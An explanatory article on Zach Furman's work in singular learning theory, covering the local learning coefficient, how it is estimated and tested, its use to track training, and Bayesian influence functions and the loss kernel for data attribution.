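# Zach Furman on singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

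## Furman's work and what the local learning coefficient measures

Zach Furman studies why neural networks learn what they learn and builds tools for measuring it. Most of these tools come from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. The central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures a trained network's complexity by the shape of its error surface rather than by the network's size.

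The earliest paper that the bibliography dblp lists under *Zach Furman* is a 2023 collaboration on the "tuned lens", a way to see what a language model would predict partway through its layers. The work on SLT followed. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested whether the LLC could be measured in large networks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) gave the fuller account in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which the AISTATS conference published in 2025. Furman, George Wang and others also applied a refined LLC to the attention heads of language models in a 2024 paper. Two papers from September 2025 extend the same ideas from networks to their data: *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025). In January 2026 Furman posted a long essay on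 the forum LessWrong, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, which argues that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs.

The 2024 papers list Furman's affiliation as Timaeus, a research group that applies SLT to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In a June 2024 abstract for a Paris seminar, CEREMADE's *Séminaire exceptionnel* (2024), Susan Wei, a co-author then at the University of Melbourne, described Furman as one of her PhD students. Furman's latest public affiliation is the University of Melbourne, as listed on the March 2026 version of the influence-function paper and in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Zachary Furman*.

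### Why counting weights misleads

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input, the weights determine the probability that the network assigns to each possible output. The loss on a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so it is close to zero when the network is confident in the right answer and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

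There are two ways to average this score. The training loss, L_n(w), is the average over the n examples in the training set, for weights w. The population loss, L(w), is the average over everything the source of the data could produce, so it is the one that matters for new examples. Researchers picture either loss as a surface over all possible weight settings, called the loss landscape, and training as a walk downhill on it. SLT is about the landscape of the population loss, because the training loss depends on which examples are in the training set.

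The classical way to measure a model's complexity is to count its parameters. By this measure, a cubic, with four parameters, is more complex than a straight line, with two. This works badly for neural networks. Lau and colleagues point to experiments in which engineers prune weights from a trained network, or "distil" a large network into a small one that imitates it. They also point to results on generalization, meaning performance on new examples. A network big enough to memorize randomly assigned labels will still generalize well when the labels are real. The parameter count is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the network generalizes in one and only memorizes in the other.

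The classical answer fails because it assumes that the model is regular. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions, and if every small change in the parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. (Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix, which holds those rates, is positive definite everywhere.) A model that breaks either condition is singular. Ordinary linear regression is normally regular, but neural networks break both conditions. For example, a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If you double the weight going into such a neuron and halve the weight coming out, the network still computes the same function.

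In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of Furman's, called rescalings like this one boring. They exist all over the landscape, and if nothing else were going on one could factor them out and carry on as usual. SLT earns its keep from degeneracy that differs from place to place. (Degeneracy means that there are directions in which the weights can move without changing the network's behaviour, at least to first order.)

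The smallest example is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the right output is always 0, the network is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best weights form a cross. From a point out on one arm, the weights can move along that arm without causing any error. At the centre they can move along either arm, but not along both at once. If the right output instead equals the input, the best weights lie on the smooth curve ab = 1, which has no crossing. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the difference in geometry comes from what the network has to learn. Degeneracies in real networks are messier. Furman lists dead neurons, low-rank weight matrices and redundant structure among the things that can leave a network far simpler than its parameter count suggests.

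### Complexity as a volume

Instead of counting parameters, Furman and Lau measure how much of the weight space is almost as good as the best setting of the weights. For a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of the set of weights whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. The smaller the fraction of the weight space this set occupies, the more information it takes to specify the set. The number of bits required is −log₂ of that fraction.

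On its own this number means little, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of ε. What does have a fixed meaning is the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. Watanabe showed that, up to a constant factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where λ is the learning coefficient and m, a positive whole number, is its multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is a plain power of the tolerance. The cross above is a case with m = 2. If its loss is a²b², the fraction of the square between −1 and 1 with loss below ε is √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and one factor of the logarithm, the extra room coming from the place where the two arms meet.

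For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. The loss near its minimum is a quadratic bowl, so the tolerated region extends about √ε in each of d directions, and its volume scales as ε^(d/2). Since a smooth loss can't rise from a minimum faster than quadratically, λ can't exceed d/2 for singular models either. For the simplest degenerate cases, Murfet's shortcut is to count the squares in the loss. With ten weights and a loss that is a sum of ten squares, λ is 5. If the loss involves only eight of the weights, λ falls to 4, because the other two can change without affecting the loss.

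The local learning coefficient is the same exponent measured around one particular minimum w*. It describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks inside a small ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w*. It can therefore describe the complexity of one trained network, rather than of an architecture and a task in general. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients among the global minima.

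Two examples from Lau and colleagues show what the exponent adds. Each is a loss with two weights and a minimum of zero at the origin.

The first is w₁² + w₂². The weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is the regular value d/2. Halving the tolerance ε halves the area, so specifying the weights to the new tolerance takes one more bit.

The second is w₁²w₂⁴, where the area shrinks like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Halving the tolerance leaves about 84% of the area (2 to the power −1/4), which takes another quarter of a bit to specify. In general, halving an already small error takes another λ bits.

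The gap quickly becomes large, even though both models have two parameters. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the near-optimal weights for the first loss fill about 0.008% of the square between −1 and 1 and take 13.6 bits to specify. For the second loss, they fill 19% of the same square and take 2.4 bits to specify.

λ is neither a count of flat directions nor a measure of curvature. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that two losses can be zero on exactly the same set of weights and still have different coefficients. With a single weight, w² and w⁴ both vanish only at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, doesn't determine the coefficient either. At the origin it is entirely zero for both w₁²w₂⁴ and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, but their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2. Curvature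 affects the constant in front of the power law. In a regular model, minima differ only in that constant, because the exponent is d/2 at all of them.

Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates around the minimum, so describing the same model in other variables doesn't change its measured complexity. λ is also always a rational number. This follows from Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem in algebraic geometry. Roughly, a change of variables can turn any crossing or cusp into simple products of powers. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* in October that the AI safety organization Resolution had used AI agents to write a computer-checked version of the theorem, about 600,000 lines produced in around a week.

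### What the coefficient does in Bayesian learning

λ is a geometric quantity, and it matters for learning because of what Watanabe proved about the Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior distribution, and as data come in it raises the probability of settings that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated distribution is the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of weights w is proportional to the prior times exp(−n·L_n(w)).

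Consider how much posterior probability a whole region around a minimum w* collects. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential crushes them. What remains is roughly the height at the minimum, exp(−n·L_n(w*)), times the volume of weights within 1/n of it, and by the volume law this volume is about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy F of the region:

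F ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ log n,

with smaller terms left out and log meaning the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Loss counts in proportion to n while complexity counts only in proportion to log n, so the balance between them moves as data accumulate.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.6 and λ = 2, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.5 and λ = 10.

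| Examples (n) | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.2 | 96.1 |
| 500 | 312.4 | 312.1 |
| 1,000 | 613.8 | 569.1 |

At 100 examples, the log probability of the simple solution is 27 units higher, so the odds in its favour are several hundred billion to one, even though it fits worse. Near 500, the two are equally probable. By 1,000, the complex solution is more probable by an even wider margin. The posterior therefore jumps from one solution to the other instead of shifting gradually, and SLT researchers call this jump a phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior tightens around the best parameter in the shape of a bell curve, without any such jump.

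Watanabe showed that the same exponent also appears in prediction: when a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over the posterior, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n. For a regular model this excess is d/(2n), so the parameter count can greatly overestimate the excess for a degenerate model. A regular model with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples would have a predicted excess loss of 10, which is far too high to be useful, although the formula isn't reliable with so few examples per parameter. If degeneracy reduces λ to 500, the predicted excess is 0.01.

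This theory describes Bayesian learners, but engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a single setting of the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, computing each step from a small batch of data. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* describes Watanabe's core theorems as rigorously proven and their meaning for modern deep learning as still speculative. Murfet said on AXRP that it is a guess by analogy, to be tested by experiment, that the posterior's jumps as n grows have a counterpart during training. He added that even for Bayesian learners the formula is asymptotic, and the terms it omits could in principle make the predicted jumps wrong for a real system.

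Furman also sees "quite a substantial gap" between Bayesian learning and SGD training, at least in theory. His favourite example is a pseudorandom function, a short, fixed recipe whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from chance. A large enough network can have such a recipe written into its weights, so a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights at once, would find it quickly. SGD training is a fast algorithm, so if it could learn the function, it would break the cryptography that relies on such functions. Furman also points to research suggesting that what a network learns early under SGD affects what it can learn later, a dependence on history that a Bayesian learner does not have.

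## How the coefficient is estimated and tested

Nobody can compute the LLC of an ordinary neural network directly from its definition. The definition depends on how a volume shrinks in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, and it uses the population loss, which no one can observe directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by moving the weights at random around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Where the landscape is degenerate, many of these moves raise the loss only a little, so the average rise is small.

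### From trained weights to a number

The method starts at the trained weights w* and defines a probability distribution over the weights around them, called the local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with a low training loss. The second is a quadratic penalty of strength γ that keeps the weights near w*. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC, because a hard boundary is awkward to enforce during sampling. The estimator sets the inverse temperature β to 1/log n. At β = 1 the distribution would be an ordinary Bayesian posterior with a prior centred on w*, and a smaller β lets the weights spread further.

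The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the local posterior − L_n(w*))

Suppose there are n = 10,000 training examples. Then log n is about 9.21 and nβ is about 1,086. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.02 higher than that of the trained weights, the estimate is about 1,086 × 0.02, or 21.7, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

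The volume exponent λ can be recovered from the average excess loss under the posterior. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, the volume density at ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβε), which gives, after normalization, a gamma distribution over ε with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ.

This calculation assumes the population loss, but the sampler can use only the training loss. At β = 1, the sampled weights have excess losses of around λ/n, and random variation in which examples are in the training set changes the loss by a comparable amount. Lowering β to 1/log n makes the excess losses log n times larger, so this variation matters less. Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimator of this kind is right on average in the limit of large n, but the proof assumes a bounded region. Lau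 and colleagues conjecture that the quadratic pull gives the same coefficient for suitable values of γ, and leave the proof to future work.

The strength of the pull, γ, also affects how far one can trust the size of an estimate. A direction where the loss has second derivative h contributes ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate instead of the usual ½. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, a direction with h = 0.001 contributes about half its proper share. With γ = 100, it contributes about 1%. A strong pull therefore lowers the estimate by undercounting directions where the loss curves only slightly. If the pull is weak, the weights may drift to a place with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative even though the true coefficient cannot be. For troublesome cases, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10.

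What remains is to draw samples from the local posterior. Traditional samplers compute the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset at every step, which is too slow for modern datasets. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses a small batch instead. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (s/2)·(−nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)) + noise,

where L_m is the average loss on a batch of m examples, ∇L_m is its gradient and s is the step size. The noise is a fresh random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with variance s. Without the noise, this would be SGD on a leash. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the bottom, and its size relative to the step makes the weights visit each region roughly as often as the local posterior prescribes. One step costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

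A run begins at w*, so the loss climbs at first and then levels off. Only samples from the level part should count, because including the climb makes the estimate too low. The step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't spread out in the time available and the estimate is again too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. As a check, Lau and colleagues compute how often an exact sampler would have accepted the steps, and aim for an average of 90–95%.

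### Three tests of accuracy

When Lau and others proposed this estimator in 2023, they compared it with known coefficients only in toy models with two weights. Furman and Lau then tested whether it works in networks of realistic size.

Using small batches gives up the mathematical guarantee that SGLD's samples follow the intended distribution, so Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard sampler that uses the full dataset. The network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty rectified linear units. They drew its weights at random and used the network to label its own training data, so those weights were a perfect solution. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates with anything from 100 to 100,000 data points, and SGLD's speed advantage grew with the dataset. Small batches therefore seem to do little harm in a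 small network, though the agreement doesn't prove that either sampler's estimates are correct.

To rule that out, Furman and Lau needed models whose learning coefficients were known, so they used deep linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the exact learning coefficient of these networks.

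A linear network with ten layers of 100-by-100 matrices has 100,000 weights. A regular model of that size would have λ = 50,000. Only the product of the matrices affects the network's behaviour. If the product has full rank, meaning that it loses no information about the input, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 5,000, which is half the number of entries in the product. The coefficient is lower if the product has lower rank.

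Furman and Lau report results for 545 randomly generated networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights and up to 40 layers. They lowered the rank of around half the matrices at random to make the networks more realistic. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range. The estimates remained accurate when they first trained the networks with SGD and measured at the weights that training found, as one has to do in practice. Some runs diverged because they tuned the sampler once for each size class, not for each network.

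The last test concerned rescaling. Many researchers have tried to explain generalization by the flatness of the loss landscape around the trained weights, usually measured with the Hessian. Laurent Dinh and others showed in 2017 that this is unreliable, because rescaling the weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. For example, take the two-weight network from the previous section, with loss (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the curvatures in the two coordinate directions add up to 4. At a = 100 and b = 0.01, the network computes the same function, but the sum is about 20,000. The LLC is 1/2 at both points, because a smooth change of coordinates stretches or squeezes small volumes only by a bounded factor, which doesn't change the exponent.

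The true LLC is invariant to rescaling, but an estimate of it might not be. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same up to statistical error. However, they had to give each group of weights its own step size, a technique called preconditioning, and they set these by hand using the rescaling factor they had applied. This comes close to undoing the rescaling before measuring. In a real network nobody knows the right factors in advance, so an algorithm would have to learn them.

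Furman and Lau also acknowledge that Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the smallest of the local ones, while the estimator measures the local coefficient at one randomly chosen minimum. They expected the two to be close but did not know whether they were. They also acknowledge that no exact values are available for deep nonlinear networks, the kind people use in practice, so the estimator's accuracy on those networks is still an extrapolation.

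### Image classifiers and language models

In the paper published at AISTATS, Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to networks for which they had no exact value to check it against. The main experiment used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They separately varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size, and the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). They repeated every run with five random seeds.

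Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with a lower LLC and higher accuracy on new images. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to tell the settings apart. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the LLC. These results fit the idea that good training settings steer the network towards simpler solutions, but a correlation across settings can't establish that simplicity causes the higher accuracy.

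Lau and colleagues also trained a network with 1.9 million weights to recognize handwritten digits, and its estimated LLC was only about 1,000. The estimate was lower with an optimizer designed to seek regions of low free energy than with ordinary SGD, as the theory predicts. For a small language model with 3.4 million weights, the estimate was again a tiny fraction of the parameter count, and it varied little over ten training runs. Both experiments used γ = 100, which suppresses gently curved directions, so comparisons between runs are more reliable than the absolute values. Lau and colleagues advise using the LLC of such models for comparisons in which only one factor changes.

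### Later checks

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, made the test on deep linear networks stricter. They point out that Aoyagi's value is only a lower bound on the LLC at a random minimum, so an estimate could match it and still be too low. Their benchmark computes the exact local value at the most degenerate minima, where the local and global coefficients coincide, in networks of up to 100 million weights. It also does so at more typical minima, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights because the calculation is so laborious.

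Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four alternatives. Two adapt the step size of each weight to its recent gradients, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, and the other two use momentum. Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but in networks of 10 million weights, the step sizes that worked for plain SGLD also made a significant fraction of its runs diverge. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less, and more often ranked the networks in the right order. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers gave values that were too high at typical minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. They recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are obvious when the step size is too large.

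They also show that existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly don't apply here, because those proofs assume the gradient doesn't grow too quickly with distance. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails with two or more layers. Why local sampling works as well as it does is an open problem.

Deep linear networks are also a limited test because their learning coefficients always equal half the difference in dimension between the full weight space and the set of perfect weights. In general, this value is only an upper bound. For the loss w⁴, for example, the bound is 1/2 but the coefficient is 1/4. Success on linear networks therefore doesn't show that the estimator can handle this stronger degeneracy, which nonlinear networks may well have.

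*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives a formula for the coefficient in one nonlinear case. The networks are shallow, their neurons square their input, and they learn addition modulo a prime p, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. For a network with K hidden neurons, the predicted coefficient of a typical solution that generalizes is K(3p − 1)/2. The estimates rose linearly with both K and p, but this support for the formula is weakened because the parameter count rises in almost the same way. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, and half the number of weights is 81,408. The study treats its estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale, so they can't distinguish between these two numbers.

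The LLC's changes during training are more informative. These networks first memorize their training examples and only much later, abruptly, start to get new ones right, which is called grokking. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples climbed, even though the estimate used only training data and training accuracy had stopped changing. The total curvature of the loss behaved similarly up to that point, but then began to rise while the LLC kept falling until it levelled off.

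The study interprets the fall as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one, but its own formulas don't settle whether this is right. For memorization they give a value of at most pK/2, or 27,136 in this example. That is below the value for the general solution unless the trained network effectively uses no more than about a third of its neurons. The two values aren't strictly comparable, however, because the one for memorization treats the first layer as frozen.

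*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared LLC estimates with how far networks can be compressed. If a low LLC means that a network can be described in few bits, networks with lower LLCs should compress further before their performance suffers. In experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, LLC estimates correlated closely with compressibility, in some cases linearly. This doesn't verify any single estimate, but it connects the estimates to something measurable without SLT.

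### Following the coefficient through training

Most uses of the LLC compare a network with earlier versions of itself. Researchers save copies of the weights throughout training, estimate the LLC of each copy, and look for periods when it changes quickly or levels off. They then examine what the network could do before and after each period. This is a central method of developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by looking at how it forms. Most other interpretability work analyzes the finished network.

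Furman and Lau tried this on a case where the stages of learning were already known. They trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs to reproduce a fixed matrix. When the initial weights are small enough, such a network first learns a map of rank 1, then one of rank 2, and so on. Between these stages it lingers near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC stepped up, so the network became more complex as its fit improved.

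The estimator requires the weights to be at a minimum, but in the middle of training they usually aren't. Furman and Lau therefore replaced the correct outputs in the dataset with the network's own current outputs. This makes the current weights a perfect solution, and the estimate then describes the complexity of whatever the network computes at that moment. In this experiment the LLC gave no information beyond what the training loss already provided. Furman and Lau point to work on small nonlinear networks and language models in which it detected changes that other measures did not.

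A single LLC for a whole network doesn't show where in the network a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, including Furman, 2024) refines the LLC in two ways to address this. The weight-refined LLC measures the complexity of one component given the rest of the network, by varying only that component's weights and keeping the others fixed at their trained values. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different set of data, such as computer code, to find out what kind of text a component handles.

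They applied both to a two-layer language model made up of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The heads' curves separated during training as the heads took on different roles. The data-refined version indicated which kinds of data certain heads had specialized in. Through this analysis, they also found a previously undescribed circuit that handles multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

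Results of this kind depend on the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the weight-refined LLC of individual heads in a four-layer model of the same type. The curves over training were consistent when they used the RMSProp sampler but not when they used plain SGLD. Some of the SGLD estimates looked plausible but were wrong, with no obvious sign of failure.

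## Tracing the influence of training data, and the case for alignment

The LLC is a single number for a network or part of it, and it doesn't show which training examples made the network that way. But the LLC is an average over a random walk around the trained weights, and the walk itself contains more information. If researchers record the loss on each example at every step, they can see which losses rise and fall together. Two of Furman's 2025 papers build on this idea, the first to trace a network's behaviour back to its training data and the second to map which inputs a network treats alike.

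### The classical influence function

Suppose a language model gives a strange answer, and its developers suspect that one document in the training set caused it. They could retrain the model without the document and compare the answers, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. The influence function, which statisticians have had since the 1970s, estimates the effect of removing a document with much less computation.

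Each training example i has a count c_i, normally 1, and training minimizes the sum of c_i·ℓ_i(w), where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. A query is any input whose loss ℓ_q is of interest. The influence of example i on the query is the rate at which the retrained model's ℓ_q changes as c_i increases from 1.

At the trained weights w*, the gradients of all the training losses cancel. Raising c_i by a small amount δ adds an unbalanced push of −δ∇ℓ_i, and the weights slide until the curvature of the total loss pushes back just as hard. They move by −δH⁻¹∇ℓ_i, where H is the Hessian of the total training loss. Multiplying by the query's gradient and dividing by δ gives

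IF(i, q) = −∇ℓ_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

with every term evaluated at w*.

With a single weight, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature. If the two gradients are 2 and 3 and the curvature is 100, the influence is −0.06, so deleting the example should raise the query loss by about 0.06. If the curvature is 0.001, the same formula gives −6,000, which is absurd, and if the curvature is zero, the formula is undefined. Degenerate networks have directions with zero curvature, so their Hessians have no inverse.

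The Hessian is also too big to work with. A network with two million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with four trillion entries. Researchers usually approximate the Hessian and add a constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. EK-FAC, the leading approximation, ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices. More data can't remove the error this introduces, and EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

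### Influence without the Hessian

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) replaces the single trained network with a distribution over weights and measures how the average query loss under that distribution depends on the count c_i. The posterior probability of weights w is proportional to the prior times exp(−Σ c_i·ℓ_i(w)).

Raising c_i by δ multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−δℓ_i(w)) before renormalization. Weights that do badly on example i lose probability to weights that do well on it. If the weights that gain also do well on the query, the average query loss falls. In symbols, E[ℓ_q] is an integral divided by a normalizing constant. Differentiating the integral gives −E[ℓ_i·ℓ_q], and differentiating the constant gives +E[ℓ_i]·E[ℓ_q]. Together,

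BIF(i, q) = ∂E[ℓ_q]/∂c_i = −(E[ℓ_i·ℓ_q] − E[ℓ_i]·E[ℓ_q]) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_q).

The influence is minus the covariance of the two losses. Nothing in the derivation needs an invertible Hessian.

Here is the calculation for four sampled settings of the weights.

| Sample | Loss on training example | Loss on query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The averages are 1.0 and 2.0. The products of the paired deviations from these averages add up to 0.12, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of samples) gives a covariance of 0.04. The BIF is therefore −0.04, so giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query. For example, raising its count from 1 to 1.1 should lower that loss by about 0.004. The correlation, which corrects for how variable each loss is, is about 0.95.

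Kreer and colleagues sample from the local posterior, so the result describes one trained network. They show that for a regular model the BIF's leading term is the classical influence function. When the pull towards w* is included, the leading term is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping constant. The next term depends on the curvatures of the two losses. This term matters when a network fits both examples perfectly. Both gradients are then zero, and so is the classical influence, but the covariance can still be positive because the same changes to the weights worsen both answers.

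According to the paper's author statement, Jesse Hoogland conceived the project and derived the local BIF, Philipp Alexander Kreer led the experiments, and Furman contributed to the theory.

### Predicting what retraining does

An influence method is useful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the data and trains again. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Kreer and colleagues tested this with ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They computed the influence of training images on the loss for each of 10,000 test images, and then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the training images. They predicted each network's losses by adding up the influences of the images in its subset, and scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the actual losses. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

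They compared the BIF with EK-FAC and two methods that need less compute. GradSim drops the Hessian and takes the product of the two gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and applies a rough correction for curvature. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same. The BIF was slightly ahead on small sets of training images and slightly behind on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK, although TRAK normally averages over several trained networks but used only one here. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

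The retraining used ordinary SGD, so the result is some evidence that a Bayesian calculation around one set of weights can predict what SGD does on altered data. The strength of that evidence depends on the score, which varied a lot from seed to seed, with the scores for the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim rising and falling together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss part of the true effect of individual examples.

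The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with about 14 million weights, 100 times, each time on a random half of a set of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC scored 0.221, and GradSim, a baseline that ignores curvature, scored 0.198. The BIF scored 0.110, even with the best sampler settings found in a wide search. The researchers attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it.

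The scores stayed stable across a range of settings on images, as long as the sampler converged, but not on language. The inverse temperature β and the pull γ help define the local posterior, so changing them changes both what the BIF measures and how accurately it is measured. Nobody yet has a rigorous rule for choosing either setting. In the ResNet-9 runs, nβ was 200 and γ was 10,000, so the pull outweighed the loss in every direction where the average loss had a second derivative below 50. As γ grows, the BIF's leading term approaches GradSim, up to sign and scale. Since the BIF beat GradSim on images, something beyond the gradients at w* must have contributed.

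### Single tokens and large models

The BIF's practical advantage is that one sampling run gives the influence of every training token on every query token, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found that the loss on "She" was strongly correlated with the loss on its French translation, "elle". The same was true of "3" and "three", and of "objectives" with "goals" and "motives".

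These matches are easy to interpret, but they are selected examples. When the query was a whole passage in which an AI assistant describes its objective function, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found training texts that were obviously related, perhaps partly because there were only 400 candidates. Much of the BIF's result came from shared tokens such as full stops.

The BIF is faster than EK-FAC on large models. EK-FAC first has to fit an approximate Hessian. The computation for this grows with the cube of a layer's width, and for Pythia-2.8B the fitted components take up 41 GiB of disk. The BIF doesn't need this step, and in a test with 400 training texts and 18 queries it was about two orders of magnitude faster on the largest Pythia models, using the same GPU memory. The gap would narrow with more queries, because EK-FAC only has to fit its Hessian once.

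This comparison measured only speed, because checking accuracy would mean retraining models of that size many times, which takes too much compute. The BIF's speed advantage is therefore largest on models where nobody has checked its predictions, and the BIF did worse in the one retraining test on a language model.

The two methods can also give the same effect opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF scored pictures of oranges as helpful to an image classifier, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both are right at different resolutions. Oranges help a network learn what fruit looks like, but "orange" is also a competing label for the lemon photograph.

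### The loss kernel

*The Loss Kernel* drops the distinction between training examples and queries. For any two inputs z and z′, the kernel is

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)),

the BIF with its sign reversed, computed for all pairs in a dataset. A high value means that the same changes to the weights help or hurt both inputs, which suggests that the network handles them with shared machinery. Furman had a larger part in this paper. The author statement credits Furman with leading the theory and the definition of the kernel, Maxwell Adam with the experiments, and Hoogland with leading the project and the writing.

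The theory predicts that if a network solves two tasks with entirely separate sets of weights, the local posterior splits into two independent parts, so the covariance between an input from one task and an input from the other is zero. To test this, Adam, Furman and Hoogland trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, using different symbols for the two tasks to encourage separate mechanisms. Over 10,000 inputs, the covariances between tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the kernel showed one cluster for each task, plus a small third one for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

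They did not know independently that the network used separate weights, so the result is consistent with the prediction but does not fully test it. They also concede that separate weights may be unrealistic in larger networks, where one neuron often serves several purposes.

The second experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. ImageNet's 1,000 labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, with fox terriers under dogs and dogs under mammals. The training data did not include the tree, but the kernel largely reproduced it. Animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, primates and birds formed their own regions. An image's 30 nearest neighbours shared a branch of the tree with it more often than chance would predict. In copies of the network saved during training, the broad split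 between animals and objects appeared first and the finer groups later.

Two details limit what one can conclude from the map. Images with the same label can be correlated for a trivial reason, because random noise in the network's last layer raises or lowers all their losses together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network this way, so they excluded pairs with the same label from the neighbour search. The map also depends on γ, the strength of the pull. An image's neighbours tended to share its colours when the pull was weak and its category when the pull was strong. Neither map is wrong, but a researcher who expects categories can tune the sampler until they appear.

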